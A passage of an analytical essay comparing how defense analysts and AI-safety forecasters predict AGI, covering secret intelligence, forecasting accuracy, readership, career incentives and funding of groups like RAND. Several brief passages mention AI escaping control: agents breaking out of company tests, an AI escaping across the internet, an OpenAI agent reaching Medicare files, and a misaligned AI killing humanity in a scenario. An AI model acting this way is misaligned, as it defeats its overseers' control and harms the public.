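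The winning method gave more weight to people with good records and other promising traits, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent. The researchers chose it after seeing the results, although several similar methods did almost as well. technicalities and colleagues point out that at least part of the advantage came from how the method combined the forecasts. When the outsiders also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse. This fits a quotation in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which puts the project's lead over the classified market at "25 or 30 percent", about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market.

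| Forecasters | Compared with | Who had secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts (Mandel and Barnes) | Nobody on the same questions | The analysts | Very accurate, slightly too cautious |
| U.S. intelligence reports (Stastny and Lehner) | Classified market | Both | Market closer by 11 percentage points |
| Outsiders, best method | Classified market | The market | Outsiders 34.7% more accurate |
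| Outsiders, prediction market | Classified market | The market | About equal |
| Outsiders, simple average | Classified market | The market | Outsiders notably worse |

Comparing the two markets is probably the fairest test of how much classified information helps, because both groups used the same kind of method and only one had access to it. On these questions, it seems to have added very little. Method made a larger difference. Good Judgment was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than the four other academic and industry teams in the tournament, a margin at least as large as its lead over the analysts.

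The two groups differed in more than their access to secrets. The outsiders had joined a forecasting tournament, while the analysts had other jobs. A commenter on the Arb review suggests that some analysts may have treated the market as a break from work and bet on subjects outside their specialty. The market also had few trades, which made its prices less reliable.

The choice of questions matters even more. Administrators of the classified market normally used sources such as the BBC, Reuters or *The Economist* to settle questions. Secrets may add little to forecasts of events that journalists will report anyway, such as an election or a border clash, but still be essential for finding a hidden weapons program. For AGI, classified information would probably be most useful for questions like how many chips a rival has smuggled, which are unlikely to appear in any tournament.

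According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), the intelligence agencies sponsored two crowd-forecasting systems between 2010 and 2020 but struggled to make the results a regular part of their analysis.

### Why people trust secrets

Secrets can change a forecast even when they do not improve it, because people tend to believe them. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers et al., 2014) reports three experiments on this. In one, participants read two real government papers from 1995 on whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper favored intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to the Lowy Institute. The researchers told participants that one of the papers, chosen at random, had once been secret. Most participants thought the "secret" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, according to a passage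 by the researchers that Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*.

This is convincing because the secret label was randomly assigned, and participants thought the same paper was better when it had the label. In another experiment, participants gave secret information more weight when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the third, they thought better of other people's decisions when these were based on secret information. Professionals who handle secrets every day might be more skeptical than these participants, but they also work in organizations that value secrecy. National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence officers, published a paper describing the intelligence community's strong preference for classified sources, which it says sometimes reduces accuracy.

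This could affect a forecast about AGI. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a secret AGI project. She then reads an intercepted message that is twice as likely to turn up if the project exists. Her odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33 percent. If the secret label leads her to treat the message as six times as likely to turn up if the project exists, she will reach 60 percent. By Mueller's logic, a mistake of that size could determine whether an attack looks worthwhile.

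AI-safety forecasters could make the same mistake with rumors from AI companies. A remark at a party that a new model is "scary" may seem more revealing than a published test, partly because few people have heard it. The experiments did not test rumors about companies, so applying their results here is only a guess. Rumors are also easy to count more than once. If three friends repeat a story they all heard from one engineer, a forecaster who treats them as independent sources would raise a probability estimate from 20 percent to 67 percent when the evidence justified only 33 percent.

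### The record of company insiders

No one appears to have done a good comparison of AI forecasts by company staff with forecasts by outsiders. For a fair test, researchers would ask both groups the same questions on the same day, record who had seen which unreleased models, and score the answers later. Companies have little reason to help, since even an anonymous forecast could reveal their plans.

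Brundage and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress in 2025, while the METR staff member who forecast software abilities underestimated it. Brundage and Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had both left OpenAI before making these forecasts, so their errors don't show how well current employees would forecast.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own measurements of how much of their research AI now does. For anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, this may be the most valuable inside information of all. However, outsiders usually cannot check how the company chose the tasks, who rated them or how much correction the AI's work needed. (Staff may also gain financially if the numbers impress people.)

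A skeptic can accept these measurements and still doubt that research is moving much faster. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. At 80 percent of the work, it goes 3.6 times as fast. The remaining work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, soon becomes the main constraint. A believer in an intelligence explosion could answer that AI's share of the work will keep growing, and the overall speedup does approach tenfold as that share approaches 100 percent. Outsiders therefore most need to know how long the remaining work takes, which a headline percentage of work done by AI does not measure.

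Employees' impressions may also be unreliable. Those in Anthropic's staff survey were much more favorable than the timings in METR's earlier trial. The staff may well have been right, but a company that relies on such impressions has inside information of uncertain quality, even if outsiders have nothing better.

### How much secrets explain

Much of what the two communities publish about AGI relies on public sources. The timeline models behind *AI 2027* start from METR's published measurements and a public set of research tasks. Kokotajlo had written a detailed scenario before he joined OpenAI, so his approach cannot have come from inside knowledge. On the defense side, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rely on news reports, company disclosures and the work of other think tanks.

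Even military AI programs leave public traces. A review of Chinese military procurement documents, cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, found sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets. They also describe an investigation by *The Insider*, *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* into a proposed deal in which Russia would give China combat data from Ukraine in return for AI technology. AI may uncover more of this material, since 87 percent of the practitioners they surveyed agreed that it can infer sensitive information from open sources.

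But AI also makes public evidence easier to fake. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool that let anyone generate false satellite images, and within a day there were pictures of invented fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. A government with its own satellites can check such a picture, while a think tank often has to trust its image supplier. Secret intelligence could therefore become more valuable, even if it has done little to improve forecasts so far.

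Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that their respondents' dates for AGI are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and the forecasting site Metaculus. If secret intelligence showed that AGI was much closer or further away than public evidence suggests, people in government should give noticeably different dates from people outside it. This comparison is an imperfect test, because some respondents had left government and others may never have seen intelligence about AI. But they answered anonymously, so those who did know something relevant could have let it affect their dates without revealing it.

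Inside knowledge could affect forecast dates a little more, but less than it seems. Suppose an employee sees a new model six months before the public does. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR's data since 2023 suggest, the unreleased model's horizon would be about 2.6 times the best public model's. An outsider who extends the same trend would already expect this. The employee learns something new only if the model is above or below the trend, and outsiders will see that too within a few months.

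Secrets may still matter, because a classified report that a cleared analyst cannot cite in a public paper may influence what she chooses to write about. A better test would be to ask the same questions of similarly trained analysts, only some of whom had read the relevant intelligence. Secrets would probably matter most for questions about the present, such as whether a rival has stolen a model or whether a company's agents have escaped from a test. The communities disagree most about whether future AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Today's unreleased models may offer some clues, but no agency or company has secret evidence from the systems that would settle the question, because those systems do not exist yet.

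## The readers each community writes for

Nobody has evidence from AI systems that do not exist yet, so anyone writing about them has to choose which possibilities to describe. The intended readers may influence that choice. Defense analysts write mostly for officials, who can buy equipment, deploy forces, deter a rival, negotiate or regulate. AI-safety forecasters write for company staff, fellow researchers, funders and the public. Some of these readers decide how a company trains a model and when to release it.

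How precise a forecast has to be also depends on what its readers can do. Suppose a contingency plan costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if AGI arrived within five years. An official should pay for it if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 2 percent, whether that chance is 20 or 60 percent. A safety researcher choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one needs a much more precise estimate of the date.

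### Mitre's testimony to the Senate

In March 2025 Mitre asked senators how the government would respond if a company announced that its AI could do the work of a million expert programmers. A senator can work on that question without a view on when the announcement will come. Mitre says that AGI is plausible and the pace of its development is uncertain, then turns directly to the consequences.

Mitre's examples suit a subcommittee on cybersecurity. The wonder weapon is a cyberattack, the non-expert builds malware, and the uncontrolled AI escapes across the internet. He and Predd had published the five problems a month earlier, so the list did not come from the senators, but he would probably have given a committee on public health different examples.

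In the remarks accompanying the testimony, Mitre asks officials to understand the technology, look for military uses and prepare for contingencies. He is most concrete about military uses, where he wants operators to experiment with AI on suitable networks with enough computing power and to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon. He also suggests using the five problems to check whether the next National Defense Strategy takes AGI seriously.

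Officials could start on all of this without deciding whether to race or slow down, and Mitre leaves that decision open. He also gives no date or probabilities, and he doesn't say what a plan for loss of control would contain. An AI-safety forecaster would probably find that last omission the most serious. If a very capable AI has already escaped, officials may have few options left, so the useful part of the plan might cover what a company does months earlier.

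### How intelligence analysts state probability

Analysts in the intelligence agencies work under stricter rules than Mitre does. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, sets out these rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. An analyst who states a likelihood must use one of two prescribed sets of terms.

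| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. An analyst might write that a rival is unlikely to have a secret AGI project, and then add that she has low confidence in this because she has only one source. She must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried official could easily take "low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely.

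The attacks of September 2001 and the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction led Congress in 2004 to demand checks on how analysts express uncertainty. National Intelligence University notes that the estimate stated levels of confidence without explaining them. The first version of the directive followed in 2007.

The scale would hide some of the numbers that matter most to AI-safety forecasters. An analyst would have to use "unlikely" for both the practitioners' median chance of losing control of AI (33 percent) and the safety leaders' median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment (25 percent). Most practitioners put extinction below 1 percent, which is lower than the scale goes. "Remote" covers 1 to 5 percent, so the expected loss from a remote chance of killing eight billion people could be from 80 million to 400 million lives.

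However, the directive tells analysts to consider alternatives to their main judgment, particularly when an improbable event could have a large impact. Loss of control over AI fits this description well. The directive also tells analysts to name indicators that each alternative is becoming more or less likely. For loss of control, an obvious indicator would be AI agents breaking out of company tests.

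ODNI also forbids analysts from shaping a judgment for a particular audience or policy, but it requires them to make their work relevant to their customers and address opportunities for action. Officials may therefore influence which questions analysts answer, but not what they conclude. This alone could produce a large difference between the two communities. An agency that receives fifty questions about Chinese chips and none about how neural networks acquire goals will write a lot about chips, even if all its analysts are honest.

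In practice, analysts may not follow the scale very often. A former intelligence writer and editor says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he handled used it. He thinks that analysts write "likely" because it works better than a specific percentage, and that their best work is often a quick email or phone call. This is only one person's recollection, but it fits the trouble Stastny and Lehner's readers had turning reports into numbers.

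### Who read *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project says its goal is predictive accuracy. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says the team did not write the scenario with any particular lesson in mind. Lifland told AXRP that the team also wanted to help people who agreed with them decide what to work on, and that they expected a story to reach more people and feel more real than an abstract argument.

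These aims are compatible if the authors chose the events for accuracy and the style for readers, which is roughly how Kokotajlo describes Alexander's rewriting. But readers also had some influence on the content. Lifland says they wrote the second ending partly to appeal to more kinds of people and avoid seeming too sure of disaster. The authors also wanted to work out what success would require. They tried to write a version in which humanity had much longer to make AI safe, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

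A story with a single path also has to leave out most shocks. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will include none of them. If the three events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. This is one reason the project's median date for AGI was later than its most likely date.

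AI Futures Project has thought about war. Its *About Us* page describes more than 30 crisis games in which players start from April 2027 in the scenario. Some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. People who read only the scenario could wrongly conclude that the project neglects the dangers that defense analysts study.

The players included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. After publication, the AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks, and team members spoke at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. Kokotajlo and Lifland also explained the scenario on the podcast of Lawfare, which covers national security law. The two communities' readers overlap elsewhere too. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports growing demand for its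 advice from both AI companies and governments.

What readers did with *AI 2027* is much harder to find out. Kokotajlo hoped they would write their own scenarios, but a contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. Lifland was disappointed that so little good work built on the scenario. Readers also focused on its dates more than the authors expected, though Lifland thinks this was partly useful because many of them came to see that AGI could arrive quickly. Some readers also thought the authors were more certain than they were. In one bet, the authors win $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and lose $100 if it does not. They would profit on average if the chance of winning were above 11 percent, but the project's post joked that they were giving money away.

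The best-known reader was Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat later interviewed Vance, who said he had read the paper. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know and raised the problem that China might not pause.

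Some critics concluded that *AI 2027* had made the vice president fear China more than AI. Others thought it remarkable that he would consider a pause at all. His answer is weak evidence for either view, because Washington had worried about Chinese technology for years before the scenario appeared. Kokotajlo worries that AI companies will cite the scenario to raise money and justify cutting corners on safety, although he thinks they would find another excuse without it.

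AI Futures Project later wrote more directly for people who could act. Its *Sitemap* (2025) lists one post on what readers can do about the scenario and another on early priorities for American policy. Axios reported that in July 2026 the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries.

### *Situational Awareness* and the case for racing

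Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on AI safety at OpenAI before he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AGI within a few years and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, much as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did. But he made a case that a national security official would recognize. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner an enormous military advantage, so the United States had to lead, protect its AI companies from spies and eventually bring the work under government control.

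Aschenbrenner kept safety in his argument. He thought a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. A one-year lead is enough if the safety problem takes six months to solve, but if it takes ten years, no lead he considers would be long enough, and only an agreement with China could provide the time. The leading country would also have to use its lead for safety, and in *AI 2027* the committee deciding whether to do so splits 6–4.

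Critics accuse him of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998. In their account, a speaker declares that something threatens survival, and the measures become possible only if the audience accepts that claim. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, many Americans accepted surveillance that they would probably have rejected a year earlier.

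In a 2023 study, the political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten dangers to humanity, from atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. He argued that great powers tend to fail to deal with such dangers when they treat them as matters of national security rather than as threats to everyone. Aschenbrenner's critics think he is pushing governments toward the same failure with AI. They expect that an American official who accepts his case will try to outrun China, and that Chinese officials will respond by going faster.

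The history does not prove that the framing causes the failure, because technologies with great military value may be both easier to describe as national security issues and harder to restrain. Governments had reasons to compete over nuclear weapons however people described them, while the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer offered no comparable military advantage.

Aschenbrenner's defenders also reply that the race was under way before he wrote, and that officials who worry about security may be the only people with enough influence to impose safety measures. The first point has some support. In February 2025 a member of a congressional commission on China told Axios (2025) that the United States should act decisively to start a major AGI project rather than wait for intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than expected. Congress created the commission to watch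 China, so its members might well have favored such a project without reading Aschenbrenner.

A hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025 supports the second point. Beall (2025) told members that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial and military advantage and an unprecedented one toward superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi saying that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out until people know it is safe, and that he was working on a bill. Politicians risk little by making such remarks at a hearing, but the remarks show that a committee focused on a rival state will listen to an argument for restraint.

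### What authors believe and what they publish

Readers could change what an author believes, or only what the author publishes. *AI 2027* differs from some of its authors' forecasts in two ways, neither of which requires a wish to please readers. AI wipes out humanity in the more pessimistic ending, but Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone at less than 50 percent. Many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote it. The authors also left the timetable largely unchanged as Kokotajlo's own median moved later, because changing it would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

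A better test would compare what one author wrote for different readers. Kokotajlo wrote detailed internal reports about the AGI race while at OpenAI, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). If those reports gave the same dates and dangers as *AI 2027*, writing for a larger audience probably changed little except the style. However, the reports are not public.

There is also some evidence of readers changing an author's mind. Kokotajlo says in jasmi.news that players in one of the project's games proposed using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, an idea he had not thought of before. Two governments that agreed to slow down could question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking the agreement, which would make it far easier to enforce. In the game, the president also used the detectors to test his subordinates' loyalty, which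 led to a coup and a countercoup.

The most useful evidence about defense analysts is the anonymous survey by the Institute for Security and Technology. The practitioners who responded gave dates for AGI and put a substantial probability on losing control of AI. Mitre gave senators neither dates nor a probability, and most contributors to the RAND collection set uncontrolled AI aside. So defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters may differ more in what they publish than in what they believe. But most of the survey's respondents did not write the Mitre or RAND texts, and many specialize in technology policy.

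An experiment could test whether readers change what analysts believe or only what they write. Researchers could give analysts the same evidence about AGI, ask half of them to write a memo for Senate staff and the other half to write one for an AI company, and then ask everyone for private probability estimates. If the memos differed but the probabilities did not, the readers would have changed only what the analysts wrote. Nobody appears to have tried this with forecasts of AGI. A short experiment would miss any effect that builds up over twenty years of answering the same officials' questions.

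## Careers, funding and the price of being wrong

An analyst may lose credibility or a sponsor for warning of a danger that never arrives, or lose a job for failing to warn of one that does. If defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters face different penalties for these two errors, they could publish opposite warnings while privately agreeing on how likely a danger is.

### When a warning pays

Suppose an analyst believes that an event has probability p. A false alarm (warning of something that does not happen) would cost her F, and a miss (failing to warn of something that does) would cost her M. If she warns, she expects to lose (1 − p) × F. If she stays silent, she expects to lose p × M. Warning is therefore the better choice when

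p > F / (F + M)

The table shows two analysts who both put the probability at 10 percent.

| | F | M | Threshold for warning | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 | Stays silent |
| Second analyst | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.9 | 9.9 | Warns |

Anyone who saw only their reports would think the defense analyst and the AI-safety forecaster disagreed about the facts. Showing them both the same new evidence might not help, because one warns when the probability reaches 1 percent and the other only when it reaches 20 percent, so anywhere in between only one of them would issue a warning.

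The formula applies when an analyst's only choices are to warn or not. An analyst who can write "10 percent" does not need a threshold, and the anonymous surveys of 2026 let people give such estimates. This may be one reason the two communities look more alike in surveys than in what they publish.

Costs to a career can also differ greatly from costs to society. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame the forecasters who had failed to warn, so for someone who cared only about reputation, M would be zero and no probability short of certainty would justify a warning. A warning without a date is much safer, since nobody can ever prove it false. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put a year in the title of *AI 2027*, which is an odd choice for people afraid of a false alarm. (A date also attracts attention, so it may have helped them in other ways.)

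### Blame for both errors

Critics faulted American intelligence agencies for missing the signs of the September 2001 attacks, and then for inferring too much from the evidence when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) argues that agencies tend to respond to such criticism by changing how readily they warn, which doesn't make them any better at recognizing a real danger. After a miss they warn more readily, which produces false alarms and a reputation for crying wolf. They then warn less readily, which makes another miss more likely.

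Two forecasters can be equally good at reading the evidence and still have very different records. For example, one might flag 84 percent of unstable dictatorships but also half of the stable ones, while the other flags only 50 percent of the unstable ones and 16 percent of the stable ones. If the evidence for each type of regime follows a bell curve, with the two centers one standard deviation apart, both forecasters have the same skill.

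Tetlock and Mellers also think that agencies protect themselves by being vague. An analyst who writes that China "might" break up if its leaders mismanage the economy cannot be proved wrong. This habit would discourage anyone in an agency from putting a date on AGI. Analysts also often answer more for following procedures than for being accurate, according to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011). An analyst who follows the rules in a routine assessment of Chinese chip factories is fairly safe even if she is wrong, but she takes a greater personal risk if she gives an unusual warning that nobody asked for.

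This account is plausible, but Tetlock and Mellers did not measure what happened to analysts' careers after each type of error, and they admit that nobody knows how much the blame reduces accuracy. Tests of national security officials have found a tendency toward false positives, which would fit a fear of misses but could have other causes. There seems to be even less evidence about security clearances. Losing one can end a career, but agencies revoke them for things like mishandling secrets, not for bad forecasts.

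Low thresholds are also familiar in defense. Tetlock and Mellers cite an account in which Vice President Dick Cheney found even a 1 percent chance of failing to detect Iraqi weapons intolerable, the same threshold as the second analyst's in the table. They would let politicians openly choose such a threshold, as long as the politicians did not press analysts to raise their probability estimates. Iraq also shows the weakness of such a low threshold, because a false alarm that contributes to a war does enormous harm.

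Defense analysts can apply the same caution to AI. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts from the premise that nobody can know how AI will develop or change national security, and its title recommends planning for bad outcomes. The missed threats that people expect to answer for may differ, however. Officials remember the inquiries after the September 2001 attacks but have no comparable memory of an AI disaster. If Tetlock and Mellers are right, a first disaster would make agencies warn about AI far more often but not necessarily judge it better.

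### The Pentagon's strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon was unusually direct about which errors it considers worse. In the artificial intelligence strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells commanders and senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

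An AI-safety forecaster will probably read "imperfect alignment" as referring to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Hegseth does not define the phrase, but elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that match the administration's plans, so he may have meant that offices should not wait for one another to agree.

Hegseth wants the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Managers of seven flagship projects must show progress every month, and the department's AI office will track how fast they deploy. He also wants officials to clear obstacles in testing and certification, and is creating a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

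An officer on one of these projects might suspect that an AI planning tool gives unreliable advice. If she asks for a delay and the tool turns out to be fine, the lost month shows up in the project's figures. If she says nothing and the tool fails two years later, she may already have another post. Suppose that before the strategy, F, her penalty for a false alarm, was 1 and M, her penalty for missing a real fault, was 9. She would then speak up at any probability above 10 percent. If the monthly reports triple F, her threshold rises to 25 percent, so she would now keep quiet about a 15 percent chance of a serious fault. But she would face no such penalty for warning that China was catching up, since that warning supports going faster.

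Thirty days is also a short time to discover how a model misbehaves. OpenAI took at least a month to learn that its agent had reached Australia's Medicare files.

There is a reasonable case for Hegseth's ranking. Soldiers can die because a useful system arrived late, and a department that updates its models quickly can also fix their faults quickly. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. The criticism is mostly fair to the monthly reports, but Hegseth also orders the department to measure how much AI systems help a mission, and a tool that failed constantly should score badly on that.

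The strategy binds people who work for the Pentagon, not every defense analyst, and it never mentions AGI. It also didn't settle what practitioners believe, since those who answered the Institute for Security and Technology's survey a few months later were almost evenly split between safety and speed. Their answers were anonymous, though, unlike an officer's monthly report.

### Grants, shares and reputation

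Many AI-safety organizations depend on philanthropic grants, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been an especially important donor. It recommended $23.2 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the 2026 summit of AI-safety leaders, and $2.4 million for alignment research at the nonprofit FAR AI. A researcher who relies on a donor worried about AI catastrophe might find it awkward to conclude that such a catastrophe is very unlikely. In the formula, F is small for this researcher because colleagues and donors easily forgive a false alarm about a danger they all fear.

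The summit provides some evidence against a purely financial explanation. Guests broadly agreed in their memos that the field was short of talent rather than money, and people with scarce skills can risk annoying a donor. Only 15 percent of respondents put technical AI safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources, ranking it tenth of 14. A group trying to protect its budgets would probably not answer that way. However, the favorites included advocacy and policy work, which many of the guests do themselves.

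Reputation may matter more than money in this small community. One critic of the survey described an echo chamber in which organizers invite people who share a set of ideas, have them read memos by the most prominent members and then report that the field's leaders agree. An organizer replied that guests' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many guests had formed their opinions long before. Guests' estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so there was no strict party line, at least in private. The community also rewards some dissent. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal for corrections to their model, and his attack on their timeline seems to have made him better known among the people he criticized.

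AI company employees who own shares gain if investors believe that AGI is close, but could lose a lot if governments decide that it is too dangerous to build. They therefore have a financial reason to predict fast progress and play down catastrophe. *AI 2027* also predicts fast progress, but it describes a catastrophe in detail.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is good evidence that he believed his forecast, though not that the forecast is right, because few people would give up that much money for a forecast they doubted. He has since built a second career on such forecasts, which could suffer if AGI turns out to be distant. So far, his group has still published later dates when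 its estimates changed.

### Who pays for RAND's work on AGI

RAND depends heavily on the military for funding, so if each community believed what its funders wanted, RAND's analysts should think like the Pentagon. *How We're Funded* gives RAND's revenue for fiscal year 2025, excluding payments to subcontractors and research that RAND started itself.

| Source | Revenue (millions of dollars) | Share |
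|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17% |
| Air Force | 55.7 | 12% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12% |
| Contributions and foundations | 91.4 | 19% |
| Everyone else, including health agencies | 135.1 | 29% |

RAND produced its main work on AGI, a collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, without a Pentagon commission. It started the initiative behind the collection independently and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. RAND's list of donors to the division that houses this work includes Coefficient Giving, the foundation Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI-safety groups.

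Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, two months before RAND began its work on AGI, though the timing alone does not show that the gift paid for this work. Open Philanthropy gave another $5.5 million for a training program and a research fund. Its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million for the center that housed the AGI initiative, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records $2.5 million in May 2025. These four gifts total $24.5 million, which is only about 5 percent of RAND's revenue for a single year but could have paid for a large part of a small program.

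DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarizes Politico's reporting that RAND helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI while receiving significant funding from Open Philanthropy. Critics of this funding worry that a few wealthy donors could shape federal rules through an institution that officials regard as neutral.

RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and Mitre told senators that it screens projects for conflicts of interest and requires staff to disclose them. RAND's publications on AGI support its claim. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy worry about loss of control, but most contributors to the collection set that danger aside. Frelinger and Mueller advise against both racing and slowing down, which contradicts both the Pentagon's strategy and the slowdown that the AI Futures Project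 wants.

Donors can still influence which subjects RAND studies, since a center for the geopolitics of AGI needs funding. They can also choose whom to trust with their money. All four gifts let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend them, and Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his earlier work in government and at a technology policy center. A donor who funds a leader with similar concerns has little need to interfere with researchers' conclusions.

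Defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters are hard to divide into two simple camps because their funding overlaps. The same philanthropy has supported RAND's analysts and the organization that gathers AI-safety leaders. RAND's list of people who gave money for particular purposes includes Tallinn, as well as Joyce Rumsfeld and her husband Donald, who was secretary of defense when the United States invaded Iraq.

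### The charge of hype

Lindsay thinks incentives distort the whole discussion. AI companies need enormous investment, so they gain when investors believe AGI is near. He cites forecasts that spending on data centers will reach $3 trillion in the United States by 2029 and more than $5 trillion overall by 2030. In his view, the companies even gain from calls for safety rules, which would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Defense contractors and the officials who buy weapons benefit from talk of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race to superintelligence. He compares this to warnings about cyberwar, which exaggerated the risk of catastrophic attacks and drew attention away from everyday espionage.

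Defense contracts are large enough to tempt people. Inkstick reports that the Army awarded the software company Salesforce $5.6 billion over ten years to provide AI-enabled systems.

But a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company is close to AGI, and the company then announces that it is. If an honest company would announce this 90 percent of the time when it was true and 30 percent of the time when it was false, the investor should raise the probability to 43 percent. If the company wants money enough to announce it 90 percent of the time either way, the announcement is not evidence, and the investor should stay at 20 percent. The company's motive is no reason to go lower. The hype therefore doesn't support Lindsay's near-zero estimate for AGI, which has to rest on his argument that machines lack judgment.

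His charge is also too flexible. If both optimism and warnings help companies sell AI, anything an executive says will seem to confirm it. Statements against the speaker's own interests, such as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, would be more useful evidence. So would measurements that outsiders can repeat, such as METR's time horizons, which do not depend on whether anyone at Anthropic wants to raise money.

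Lindsay is more convincing about how governments should react. An official should not count a company, a contractor and a procurement office as independent sources when all three gain from the same contract, just as a forecaster should not count one rumor heard from three friends as three pieces of evidence. Lindsay also points out that inflated expectations can do damage whether or not AGI is possible, for instance by causing a financial crisis when investors lose patience.

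### Who joins and who stays

Incentives may explain little of the difference in views between the two communities if people join the one that already suits their beliefs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer science graduates expect AI to cause a catastrophe. If 20 percent of the worried graduates go into AI safety and only 2 percent of the others do, the field gains 20 worried people and 18 unworried ones. Worried people then make up 53 percent of the entrants, compared with 10 percent of all the graduates, even though nobody has changed their mind or felt pressure to.

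In the debate that followed the survey of AI-safety leaders, a critic argued that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to work on AI safety at all. The critic added that those who worry mainly about the harm AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk. An organizer accepted that such an event naturally selects for people who take existential risk seriously.

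The best evidence for selection comes from AI researchers outside the safety community. In autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals estimated when machines could do all human tasks or occupations. About half of their answers fell between roughly 2045 and some date after 2120, while the middle half of the safety leaders expected AGI between 2031 and 2036. These researchers have as much training in machine learning as anyone, so if that training were enough to produce early dates, they should have given early dates too.

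The comparison exaggerates the effect of selection. The researchers answered more than two years earlier, before a period of rapid progress, and automating every job is harder than automating 90 percent of them. But an older survey and a stricter definition are unlikely to explain a gap of several decades on their own, so selection probably accounts for part of it.

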